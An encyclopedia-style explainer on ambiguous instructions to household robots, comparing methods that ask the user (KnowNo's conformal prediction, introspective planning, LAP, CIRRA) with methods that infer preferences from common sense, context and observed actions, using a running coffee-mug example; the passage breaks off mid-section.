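# Ambiguous instructions to household robots: asking the user or acting on assumed preferences

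## What makes an instruction to a household robot ambiguous

Household robots cook, tidy, fetch and clean in people's homes. Researchers class them as embodied agents, AI systems that perceive a physical or simulated place and act in it. Many newer household robots take orders in ordinary language, and people leave things out when they give such orders. A human helper usually fills the gaps without noticing them. A robot may fill them wrongly, or it may stop to ask about things that anyone would know. Researchers have proposed several rules for when a robot should ask its user and when it should act on its best guess, and they disagree about which is right.

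*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether language models notice ambiguity in kitchen tasks, describes a scene with a ceramic mug, a glass mug, two sponges, coffee, a coffee machine, a milk glass and a green tea bag. The user tells the robot to make a coffee and pour it into a mug. The instruction is ambiguous because the user wants the ceramic mug but does not say so.

### From words to steps

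The robot's planner, which turns an instruction into steps, has to deal with this ambiguity. It is usually a language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical design, called KnowNo. An object detector lists what is in front of the robot, and that list goes into a text prompt with the user's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The language model writes four candidate next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then scores the five letters as answers to a multiple-choice question. It scores letters rather than the steps themselves because the probability a language model gives to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, which makes the scores of differently worded steps hard to compare. Once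 the robot or the user has settled on an option, a low-level controller turns it into movement.

Ivanova and colleagues use a similar prompt for longer tasks and add the steps the robot has already taken. Planners built on vision-language models can work without the object list. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) test models that must produce a plan from a photograph and an instruction.

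In the coffee task, Ivanova and colleagues pair the order with a version that differs in one word, "pour it into a ceramic mug", and the plans for the two differ only at the pouring step. At that step the planner has two candidates, and nothing in the prompt favours either. The model may still score one well above the other. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, point out that training data can bias a planner towards certain options when several would fit, so a high score for the glass mug may not reflect this user's preference. Because the choice comes late, the robot can start the machine at once and ask about the mug while the coffee brews.

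### The definition

Ivanova and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous if, given the state of the environment, at least one step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice at that step may have undesirable consequences.

Under the first half of the definition, whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the scene. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous if there are three cups on the counter but clear if there is only one. The open choice can also be about the order of the steps or how to do one of them, such as whether to add a sauce slowly or all at once.

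An instruction is not ambiguous if the user doesn't care which option the robot picks. Two identical mugs do not make a request for coffee ambiguous. Ren and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a soda and would accept either the Coke or the Sprite on the table. Ivanova and colleagues exclude such cases from their test, in which every ambiguous task has exactly one intended reading, though they accept that "Bring me something sweet" is a normal thing to say to a robot. The robot often cannot tell whether a choice matters, because only the user knows. The same words in the same kitchen can therefore be ambiguous when one person says them and clear when another does.

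Whether an instruction is ambiguous also depends on what the robot can do. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who says "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. A cooking robot fixed in the kitchen can take this as a clear request to make coffee. A cleaning robot can't help. A massage robot could help but needs more information, so the request is ambiguous only for that robot.

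Finally, ambiguity depends on the history between user and robot, which most tests simplify. If someone has just said "Bring me the ceramic cup" and then says "Put the cup on the kitchen table", the second instruction is clear however many cups there are. Ivanova and colleagues deliberately ignore earlier sessions so that every method has the same information, and Yeke and colleagues do the same. Their tests therefore resemble a robot's first day in a home more than later days, when it would have past sessions to draw on.

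### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Earlier collections of ambiguous instructions sorted them by linguistic form: vague places, vague numbers, and vague names for objects. Ivanova and colleagues object that this gives the robot no guidance, since a vague place and a vague object call for the same response. They instead sort instructions by the knowledge that would resolve the ambiguity.

| Type | Instruction | Open choice | What a good robot does |
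|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Chop the vegetables and place them in a mixing bowl | Large bowl or small bowl | Always asks |
| Common sense | Crack two eggs into the blender | Chicken eggs or goose eggs | Usually acts without asking |
| Safety | Heat up some water and prepare a cup of black tea | Kettle or microwave | Usually acts without asking, though an obvious question is more forgivable here |

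The mug belongs in the first row. A latent preference is something a particular user wants but has not said. A robot acts on an assumed preference when it infers a latent preference and acts on it without asking at that moment.

The people who labelled the data decided which row a task belongs in by imagining that a stranger had given them the order. If you would ask the stranger about a detail, such as which mixing bowl to use, it is a preference. Hardly anyone would ask a stranger who wanted a salad whether to wash the vegetables, so that is common sense, or safety if you think unwashed vegetables are dangerous enough.

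Ivanova and colleagues say that the line between the last two types is loose. Their tea task is a safety case in the labelling instructions but a common-sense case among their sample results. This matters little, because the robot should normally act in both cases. The line between preferences and the other types matters much more, and it is also loose. A household that keeps goose eggs may have plans for them. Many people heat water for tea in a microwave, which is unsafe according to the dataset's answer. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks reflect the kitchen habits of English-speaking cultures.

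Researchers disagree about which instructions call for a question. Ren and colleagues' leading example of when a robot should ask is the order "place the bowl in the microwave", given with a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. Liang and colleagues class the same kind of choice as an ambiguity that the robot can resolve by considering safety. Under the table above, the robot would take the plastic bowl, usually without asking. Asking the user is therefore good behaviour under the first view and an unnecessary interruption under the other two.

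### Grice's maxims and the unwashed salad

The expectation that a robot should keep quiet about the obvious comes from the philosophy of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study systematically how speakers mean something other than what their sentences mean. He held that people in conversation follow a Cooperative Principle, contributing what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under its maxims, speakers are truthful, relevant and clear. They also follow a maxim of quantity, which, in the wording that Davies (2000) reproduces, is to be as informative as the exchange requires but no more informative than that.

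The second half applies to requests for food. Someone who orders a salad does not mention washing the vegetables, because everybody washes them and a reminder would be unnecessary. The cook can therefore assume that the salad should be made the usual way. Ivanova and colleagues expect a person who wants the vegetables unwashed to say so, and do not expect the robot to check. Grice's theory allows for such exceptions. When someone answers a party invitation with "I have to work", hearers infer that she is not coming, but she can cancel the inference by adding that she might get away early. Adding "and don't wash the lettuce" to a salad order likewise cancels the assumption that the salad should be made the usual way.

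This stretches Grice a little, since he framed his technical notion around statements. According to the encyclopedia, orders and meaningful silences closely resemble it but fall outside it. Grice also considered practical help, however. In *The Cooperative Principle*, the blogger Idiomdrottning quotes his remark that someone who needs four screws expects you to hand over four, rather than two or six.

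A harder problem is that the maxim of quantity also applies to the mugs, where it can support the opposite conclusion. A user who cared about the mug would have said which one, so perhaps not specifying means that either will do. Ivanova and colleagues decline that inference because preferences are variable and hard to predict. Which reading is right depends on whether the user remembered, while speaking, that there were two mugs, and the robot can't observe that. If the user had forgotten the glass mug, "a mug" would have seemed informative enough. The mug is a small case of indeterminacy, which the encyclopedia lists among the standing difficulties of Grice's theory.

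In this argument, Ivanova and colleagues also explicitly assume that people talk to robots nearly as they talk to each other. If that is true, some clarifying questions are normal. They cite figures that put clarifications at about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions.

### Missing intent, missing observation and impossible orders

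The information a robot is missing can also be in the room. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) distinguish two situations that look alike to the robot. In one, the robot has seen the scene well enough but doesn't know what the user intends, which only the user can tell it. In the other, the robot hasn't seen enough because a label faces away, print is too small to read, or the object is outside the camera's view. It can then get the missing information by looking again.

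Liu and Yang built a robot arm with a camera near its gripper, which could move to a new viewpoint, ask the user or select an object, and they compared it with three methods that kept the camera still. In one scene the user wanted the first volume of two books with the same title. The moving robot found the volume marker after sixteen new views and no questions, while the two still-camera methods that could ask got the right book with one question each. Asking can therefore replace looking, which can be slow, but it burdens the user. It can't always replace looking, because when the user wanted a medicine box outside the initial view, both of those methods asked about the boxes they could see and then took a wrong one. In another scene three medicine boxes were in plain sight, and no viewpoint could reveal which one the user wanted. Looking closer still improved the question, because the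 robot could offer the medicines by name, whereas a still-camera method asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". Liu and Yang ran each method only once in each of nine scenes, so the trials illustrate the difference between what looking and asking can resolve but don't measure how often it matters.

In the coffee example, if a cereal box hides the glass mug, the robot sees only one mug and the order looks clear when it is ambiguous. The robot can also see ambiguity where there is none, if both mugs are visible but it cannot tell which is ceramic. If it already knows that its user drinks only from ceramic, it needs to look more closely at the mugs and does not need to ask the user.

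Missing intent can include personal facts as well as preferences. In a trial of *OntoPlan* (2026), a planning system for household robots, a user asked the robot to move "the vase Anna gifted me" to "my bedroom". The robot asked whether a vase it had located was the right one and which of four bedrooms belonged to the user, since it could not have learned either fact from a camera. It completed the task when the user answered, but failed when a fixed automatic reply replaced the user's answers.

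Some orders have no good reading to find. Yeke and colleagues sort the instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, and next to ambiguous ones ("Move the wooden block to the edge of the table", with several blocks) and subjective ones ("Hand me my favorite drink") they put these:

- physically impossible orders, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup
- orders that contradict themselves, such as handing over a block without touching it
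- requests beyond the robot's equipment, such as smelling an orange
- false premises, such as turning off a monitor that is already off
- orders about an object that is not in the scene.

They call the right response to all of them abstention, meaning that the robot doesn't act because it cannot carry out the instruction as given, and they count asking a clarifying question as one form of it. Strictly speaking, though, the answer to a clarifying question rules out at least one reading of the instruction. Knowing which cup the user meant won't make the keyboard fit, so the robot can only report the problem. The absent object is a borderline case. Yeke and colleagues show each model a single still image, so an object outside the frame counts as missing, whereas Liu and Yang's robot could search for it.

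### The robot's moves and its two errors

With two mugs on the counter, the robot can ask, assume or look further. It can do something the user did not want, or ask a question the user did not need to hear. Liang and colleagues call these overstepping, when the planner is certain but wrong, and overasking, when the planner is uncertain although the task is clear. A robot that asks at every step will almost never pour into the wrong mug but will be tiresome to live with, while one that never asks will avoid interrupting its user but use the wrong mug whenever it guesses wrong. The stakes vary greatly from order to order. Coffee in the glass mug is a small disappointment, but Ren and colleagues warn that a metal bowl in the microwave could start a fire. A needless question is only a small annoyance, but it may come several times a day.

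Nearly all the research uses two figures. The success rate is the share of tasks that the robot completes as the user intended, and the help rate is the share of cases in which it asks the user. Ren and colleagues aim to reach a success rate that the user has chosen with as little help as possible. Liang and colleagues point out that the help rate can mislead on its own, because a good planner should ask whenever the instruction is ambiguous. If half the instructions in a kitchen leave a choice like the one between the mugs, a robot with a help rate of zero is guessing half the time.

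## The case for asking whenever more than one reading remains

The most cautious rule for the two mugs is to ask which one, since answering takes the user only a few seconds. Deciding when two readings really remain is harder, because a language model can nearly always produce another candidate step. KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) was the first language-based planner to decide this with conformal prediction. This statistical method uses labelled past cases to build sets of options that contain the right one with a chosen probability. The user sets how often the robot should succeed, and the robot asks whenever the set for that success rate contains more than one option.

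### How KnowNo decides

The probabilities that KnowNo's planner gives its five lettered options are unreliable on their own, because an option given 0.90 may be right much less than 90% of the time. KnowNo therefore checks how much probability the same model gave to the right option in earlier cases.

1. Someone collects N calibration cases, each with a scene, an instruction and the step the user really wanted. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks.
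2. The planner runs on each case x, and the system reads off f(x, y), the probability it gave to the right option y. The nonconformity score is s = 1 − f(x, y), so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability.
3. The user picks an error level ε. The system sorts the scores and takes q, the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new situation the system keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set, C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q}.
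5. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the user the set and asks. The user picks the right option, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Suppose a robot has 19 calibration cases and its user accepts an error level of 20%. Then k = 20 × 0.8 = 16, and q is the 16th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.70, every option with a probability of at least 0.30 stays in the set. If the planner gives the ceramic mug 0.48 and the glass mug 0.41, both stay and the robot asks. If the planner gives the glass mug 0.90 and the ceramic mug 0.08, only the glass mug stays and the robot pours, even if the user wanted the ceramic one.

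Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the right option with at least the chosen probability:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

The proof depends on where the new case's score ranks among the 19 old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the old cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In 16 of those places, it is no higher than the 16th smallest old score, so the set includes the right option. If the user always picks the right option when the robot offers it, the robot goes wrong only when the set omits that option, so it chooses correctly in at least 80% of cases.

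This argument does not require a good model. When Ren and colleagues swapped their planner's model for GPT-3.5, the new model favoured options D and E and neglected A and B. In their kitchen test, 87% of plans were still correct, against a target of 85%, but the robot asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%. Probably the best argument for this scheme is that a worse model leads to more questions for the user but about the same number of mistakes.

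### A guarantee that holds only on average

A robot with a guarantee can still pour into the wrong mug without asking, because the guarantee applies to all orders taken together, not to each kind of order. Take, for example, 100 orders in one kitchen at the 20% error level. In 80 of them, the prediction set contains the right option. The other 20 are orders for coffee, and each time the planner scores the glass mug at 0.90 and the robot pours without asking. If the user wants the ceramic mug half the time, the robot pours wrongly ten times, and the sets contain the right option in 90 of the 100 cases. If the user always wants the ceramic mug, the robot gets all 20 coffee orders wrong and still meets the 80% guarantee.

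Ren and colleagues report a real case of this kind. A robot was told to "Put the soda in the drawer" when there were two drawers, and a Coke, a Sprite and a bag of crisps on the counter. KnowNo's set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. The user did mean that option, and the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the single option to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the robot would still have put the Coke in the top one without asking.

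KnowNo reflects the view that a robot should ask whenever several readings remain, but it tests whether the model gives more than one option enough probability. This saves questions when the model favors what most users want, but users with unusual habits bear most of the errors. Coffee in the wrong mug and a metal bowl in the microwave also each count as one failure toward the error level.

The guarantee also averages over all possible calibration sets, whereas a robot has only one. With 19 cases, about 13% of possible calibration sets would give coverage below 70%, although the average is 80%. For a fixed calibration set, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v, where v is (N + 1)ε rounded down. Ren and colleagues use this distribution to choose a stricter error level. With 400 cases, a robot that should reach 85% coverage with 99% certainty has to be calibrated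 for about 89%.

### Plans with several steps

Making coffee takes several steps. A robot that chooses each step correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, completes a three-step plan about 61% of the time. Calibrating step by step also invalidates the ranking argument, because each action changes the situations that follow, so they are no longer independent draws from the same source.

KnowNo instead calibrates on whole plans. It scores a plan by its weakest step, the one where the model gave the right option the least probability:

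f(plan) = min over steps t of f(xₜ, yₜ)

If the correct steps of a coffee plan score 0.95, 0.88 and 0.41, the plan takes the lowest score, 0.41, and its nonconformity score is 0.59. The quantile of the plans' nonconformity scores gives a single threshold, which the robot applies at every step. It doesn't need to see the whole plan in advance, because the lowest of several numbers meets a threshold exactly when all of them do.

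The calibration plans record the situations the robot faces after a series of correct steps. A real run matches them as long as each prediction set contains the right step, because the robot then either takes that step or the user picks it. The guarantee limits how often any set in the plan omits the right step, so it also applies to the completed plan. Covering the whole plan requires a lower threshold, because a longer plan has more chances of including a step where the right option scores low. The lower threshold admits more options at every step, including the easy ones.

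### Results on two robots

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorted toy food. In each trial, three items sat on a table, and the arm had to put the ones a simulated user liked on a blue plate and the rest on a green one. The prompt included only some of the user's tastes, such as liking corn and disliking pretzels. The single-step test used a mobile robot that fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a chosen level. They set that level so that Simple Set would plan as accurately as KnowNo, which makes the help rates comparable.

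| Robot | Method | Correct plans | Success rate | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting arm | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting arm | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen robot | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen robot | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
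| Kitchen robot | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate on the sorting task, from 38% to 74%, but the robot asked a question in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues designed these tasks to be ambiguous, so the figures are not an estimate of how often a robot would ask for help in an ordinary home. In their simulated tests at the 85% target, the help rate ranged from 18%, when the instruction used an odd name for an object, to 79%, when it left the number of objects vague.

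The guarantee covers the kitchen robot's choices but not how well it carries them out, so a user who sets the target at 85% gets a lower rate of completed tasks. The robot's plans were right in 87% of cases, above the 85% target, but it carried out a chosen step correctly only about 86% of the time, and the success rate fell to 76%.

Some of KnowNo's gains over Simple Set came from needing only one acceptable option in its set when several would satisfy the user, rather than from better estimates of what the user wanted. Told "Bring me something to drink" in front of a bottled tea, a Red Bull and a Pepsi, any of which would do, KnowNo kept only the tea and fetched it, while Simple Set kept a second option and asked the user.

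### Giving the planner reasons

A guarantee against wrong choices does not prevent needless questions. Liang and colleagues measured these on kitchen tasks with added safety problems, using GPT-4 and an 85% target. KnowNo asked for help in 51.3% of the tasks that were clear. Its questions were also often poor, since 51% of its prediction sets contained an option that did not fit the instruction. If a user requests soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, it counts as having asked for help, even though an apple is not a soda.

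Their remedy, introspective planning, gives the model examples of reasoning before it chooses. To build a knowledge base, people first mark the valid options in a few hundred training tasks. For "Place the tray in the oven", with a metal and a plastic tray on the counter, they would mark the metal one. The language model then receives the marked answer and writes an explanation of why it is right. The system stores each explanation under a numerical summary of its instruction. When a new order arrives, the system finds the three stored instructions most similar to it and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then lists its options, reasons about which are valid and scores them, and conformal prediction runs as before. Showing the model the answer first matters, because two rival methods that let the model write its own reasons without human labels often stored misleading ones.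 A knowledge base of 100 to 200 tasks gave most of the benefit.

On the same test, introspective planning with conformal prediction asked for help in 6.4% of clear tasks, compared with 51.3% for KnowNo, and its overall help rate was 63.0%, compared with 77.5%. When the robot acted without asking, it was wrong in 21.6% of cases with introspective planning and 35.3% with KnowNo. But introspective planning acted without asking more often, in 37% of cases compared with 22.5%, so both methods acted wrongly without asking in about 8% of all cases. The user therefore benefited almost entirely from being asked fewer needless questions.

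Liang and colleagues also tried introspective planning without the conformal step, letting the model state which options were valid. This version performed best. It never asked about a clear task, was wrong in only 3.8% of the cases in which it acted without asking, and included the user's intended option among its answers 96.5% of the time. They describe a trade-off in which the guarantee makes the robot more conservative. The value of that guarantee is open to question, because a score of 96.5% on 200 test tasks is itself good evidence of how the robot will do on similar tasks, and the conformal guarantee also holds only for similar tasks. Conformal prediction does let the user choose a target, such as 85% or 95%, and adjusts the threshold to match.

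### Ruling out impossible and unsafe steps

Another way to avoid needless questions is to remove bad options before counting them. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply the model's probability for each option by a feasibility score and keep the options whose product exceeds a threshold. They offer three such scores:

- The context score is 1 if every object in the option appears in the robot's list of the scene and 0 otherwise. It removes steps that involve objects the model has made up.
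- The perception score is the average confidence with which a vision model finds those objects in the camera images.
- The prompt score comes from asking the language model whether the step is "possible and safe" in this scene and reading the probability it gives to "True".

When a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are beside the microwave, the prompt score puts the metal bowl below the threshold. Only the plastic bowl remains as an option, so the robot proceeds without asking, although KnowNo was designed to make it ask in this case.

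In KnowNo's kitchen tasks, LAP with the context and prompt scores combined needed help in 42% of cases to reach a 70% success rate, while KnowNo needed it in 63%. In the simulated block-moving tasks, LAP with the context score alone needed help in 8.9% of cases to reach a 60% success rate, while KnowNo needed it in 30.1%. Mullen and Manocha tried many thresholds and compared the methods where their success rates matched, so these figures carry no guarantee, although LAP's scores could be calibrated the way KnowNo's are. Few households would accept a robot that fails three or four times in ten, but LAP's advantage also held at most other success rates. A much simpler method, in which the language model just states whether it is certain, came close to LAP in the block-moving tasks at 77%, the only success rate it could reach.

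Feasibility scores don't resolve the ambiguity in the coffee example. Both mugs are on the counter and safe, so both products stay high and the robot asks. On this view, it should ask, because the remaining question is about the user's preference.

### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

KnowNo and LAP need the probabilities behind the model's answer, and some commercial models return only text. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, replace the probabilities with repeated sampling in a method called LofreeCP. Estimating a single probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take 9,604 samples. Conformal prediction, however, depends only on the order of the scores, and a rough count can give a usable order. LofreeCP therefore puts the same question to the model about 30 times and computes, for each distinct answer:

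score = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S

F is the share of samples with this answer. Frequency alone leaves many ties, since an answer that appears in 12 of 30 samples gets the same score whether the other 18 are identical or varied. H, the normalised entropy, measures that variation and breaks ties between different questions. S is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most frequent answer and breaks ties within one question. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ come from a separate set of validation cases. If the right answer to a calibration question never appears among the samples, it gets an infinite score.

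The quantile and the guarantee then work as in KnowNo. But if the model never produces the right answer in more than a fraction ε of calibration cases, those cases get infinite scores and no finite threshold reaches the target. Su and colleagues tested the method on trivia and exam questions, where its sets were mostly smaller than those of methods that used the probabilities. Ivanova and colleagues later tested it, KnowNo and LAP on household tasks in AmbiK, and all three did poorly.

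### CIRRA and the rule without a threshold

*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule more literally, in a household system that handles orders arriving while the robot is busy. Before fitting a new order into the current plan, a language model checks whether each action in it matches exactly one of the robot's skills and whether the place to do it is known. If either check fails, the robot asks a question rather than inferring what is missing, and offers a short list of readings that fit its skills, the rooms of the house and the current scene. The system uses no calibration set or error level, so it provides no guarantee.

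The CHIRP test has 120 written episodes, each of which stops when a new order arrives. The robot must merge the order into its current task, queue it, interrupt its work or ask the user. Asking is the right answer in 21 episodes, with orders such as "Bring me my mug" and "Add my usual sauce". Nine of the 21 are there because the designers decided that a vague destination never counts as a known room. One of these is "The kitchen recycling goes out too", which most people would expect a helper to work out. A robot that took the recycling where it went last week would get the episode wrong.

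CIRRA chose the right one of the four responses in 74.2% of episodes with a small language model and in 91.6% with a larger one. Most of the small model's 31 errors ended in a clarifying question rather than a wrong action, so weak language understanding mainly led to extra questions, as it did with KnowNo. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on a humanoid robot, but those trials did not test how it handled ambiguous orders.

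### When the home differs from the calibration cases

The ranking argument holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A manufacturer would most likely calibrate the robot in a laboratory but sell it for use in thousands of kitchens. Ren and colleagues imagine the robot collecting its calibration cases at home, from a user who tells it each time what she wanted. That would satisfy the assumption for her kitchen, but she would have to answer about 400 questions before the robot could justifiably skip any.

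Work on robot movement treats the problem as serious. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) states that conformal safety guarantees for motion planning collapse when the robot's environment differs from the one that supplied its data. The evidence from kitchen tasks is milder. Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo, with its 85% target, on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The success rate was 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, compared with 83% on familiar tasks in each case. Differences this small on 100 tasks could easily be chance, and the unfamiliar tasks still took place in much the same kind of kitchen.

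Changing the settings of a robot's language model after calibration can make its answer sets less reliable than moving the robot to a different kitchen would. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the tasks and the trained model fixed and varied only the model's numerical precision, which engineers lower to save memory, and its temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less even. They tested eight small models on hard multiple-choice questions, aiming for answer sets that included the right answer 90% of the time. The sets did so 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same in calibration and use. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

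This could happen with the mugs. Suppose the planner gives the glass mug 0.60 and the ceramic mug 0.35, and the threshold is 0.30. Both mugs are above the threshold, so the robot asks. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which turns these into about 0.74 and 0.25. The ceramic mug is now below the threshold, so the robot pours without asking, although neither the kitchen nor the trained model has changed. A software update that shrinks the model to fit a cheaper computer could have a similar effect. On other tasks and models, Doula and Mühlhäuser found only slight losses, or sets that were larger than necessary. One safeguard they examine is to calibrate under every setting the robot might use and keep the most cautious threshold. This restores the guarantee by enlarging the sets, which in a household usually means more questions.

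The guarantee also requires that the user pick the right option whenever the robot offers it, which real users do not always do, and that the text description of the scene be correct. Mullen and Manocha tried 20 scenes in which a vision-language model wrote the list of objects instead of a person, and in four of them the model listed an object that was not there.

### Small sets and frequent questions

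Ren and colleagues present KnowNo as keeping human help to a minimum. The method minimises the average number of options in the set, and only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A user cares more about how often the robot interrupts her, which depends on how many sets contain more than one option. For example, a robot that always produces two options asks every time, while one that produces one option half the time and three the other half asks half as often, with the same average of two.

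In KnowNo's own tests, fine-tuning the kitchen robot's language model cut the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67%. The reduction came from sets of three or four options that still had more than one left, so users had fewer options to choose from but were asked just as often. Ren and colleagues name the number of single-option sets as a better target for future work.

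Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, designed a nonconformity score to produce more single-option sets. On image labelling and multiple-choice questions, it increased their number, sometimes by more than 20%, with hardly any change in average set size. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, change the planner itself. They observe that conformal planners ask for help more often as the user demands higher reliability, and that the help rate can become prohibitive. They attribute this to language models being trained without prediction sets. During fine-tuning, they recompute the threshold δ at regular intervals and add a penalty when the set contains both the right action and the most probable wrong one. The penalty grows with the amount by which the wrong action's probability exceeds δ. Calibration after fine-tuning works as in KnowNo,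 so the guarantee still holds. In a simulated grid world, the fine-tuned planners asked for help less often than the alternatives.

This penalty applies to every rival option, whether the model included it by mistake or the user might have meant it. Removing an apple from a choice of sodas spares the user a silly question. Pushing the ceramic mug below the threshold also removes a question, and the average guarantee still holds, but a user who wanted that mug gets her coffee in the glass one.

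## The case for inferring what the person wants and acting

A housemate would often know which mug to use without asking, perhaps because she remembers that the user drinks from the ceramic one or notices that the glass one is dirty. Several groups of researchers think a robot should work the same way. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, start from Grice's idea that speakers leave out what the listener can supply. They contrast two robots whose user comes home hungry. One asks which food, whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. The other has watched the user's habits, so it washes an apple and leaves it on the table near the door. On this view, the robot that asks has failed to use evidence it already had.

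Min, Puig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Situated Instruction Following* that if a robot demands a detailed explanation of every job, its user may find it easier to do the job herself. They accept that clarification is sometimes necessary but point out that it burdens the user. They study orders whose meaning is clear to anyone who pays attention to the house and the speaker. Instead of asking, a robot can draw on what people generally do, what this user is doing now, and what she has done before.

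### What most people would do

Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Housekeep*, argue that a robot should not need an explicit goal to tidy a house. They showed 372 people an object and a room and asked, for each piece of furniture in the room, whether the object would be there in a tidy home, an untidy one, or neither. Ten people judged each combination of object type and room type, and a place counts as correct if more than half of them chose it for a tidy home. The resulting test has 1,799 objects. In each trial, a simulated robot enters an unfamiliar house with seven to ten objects in it, three to five of them out of place, and receives no instructions.

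The robot's planner ranks places for an object by multiplying two probabilities:

P(room, furniture | object) = P(room | object) × P(furniture | object, room)

It needs both because a plate belongs on a kitchen counter but not on a bathroom counter. The researchers got the estimates from RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on some of the human judgments. The robot correctly placed 30% of objects from categories it had trained on and 23% from new categories, and it tidied a whole house in about 1% of trials. These scores are out of date, since RoBERTa is tiny by current standards.

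The disagreement among the human judges matters more today. Kant and colleagues also ran a robot that could look up the judgments. It put every object in a place that the majority approved, but on average only about 65% of the judges agreed with a placement. People agreed most about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and least about fruit, medicines and packaged food. A better model can predict the majority's preference more accurately, but some people will still want something else. A robot can use common sense to choose a mug over a milk glass for coffee, but not to work out which of two mugs the person wants.

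### What the person is doing now

Someone who asks for a cup while wearing rubber gloves at the kitchen sink probably wants the dirty cup from the living room. The same person at the bathroom sink probably wants a clean one. Min and colleagues use this example to argue that the situation can make an ambiguously worded order clear.

One study used 480 test tasks in ten simulated houses, which the robot explores first. In one type of task, a person then says "Bring me a mug", adds that she will be taking a bath, and walks off. If there is one bathroom, the robot should fetch the mug and go there. If there are several, it should follow her just long enough to see which one she is heading for, which makes asking unnecessary.

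With perfect vision and grasping, a planner based on GPT-4o completed 75% of the ambiguous tasks of this type but only 15% of the clear ones. A simpler planner based on GPT-3.5 completed 65% and 4%, respectively. Both usually classified the evidence as insufficient even when only one room fitted, and kept following the person. Min and colleagues count a clear task as failed if the robot follows for more than 50 time steps, since needless following makes it less useful. Following for too long is similar to asking too many questions. Those models are out of date, but a robot that watches instead of asking still has to decide when it has seen enough.

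*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) applies the idea to requests such as "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Its method infers the person's overall plan from her earlier actions before working out what "that" refers to.

The most exact version of this approach comes from Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Inverse planning means reasoning backwards from what someone does to the goal that would make it sensible. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a goal and a plan in which both she and the robot take part. She carries out her share of the plan and mentions a few of its steps aloud. Leaving out the details of the plan, the probability of a goal g, given her actions a and her words u, is

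P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(u | g)

The ∝ sign means the results for all goals are then rescaled to add up to one. P(g) is how likely the goal was beforehand. For P(a | g), CLIPS estimates how much effort it would take to reach the goal after each action the person could have taken. The less effort, the higher the probability it gives that action. For P(u | g), it takes a few important steps from the plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely a speaker is to express them in those words.

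Suppose the user puts the glass mug in the sink and then asks the robot for coffee in "a mug".

| | Wants the ceramic mug | Wants the glass mug |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of putting the glass mug in the sink | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of saying just "a mug" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A person who wants the glass mug has little reason to put it in the sink, except perhaps to rinse it. She would also probably mention the sink, whereas someone who wants the ceramic mug can call it "a mug" because it is the only one still on the counter. The action alone would raise the probability that she wants the ceramic mug to 80%, and the words alone would raise it to 75%. Together they raise it to 92%.

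CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals:

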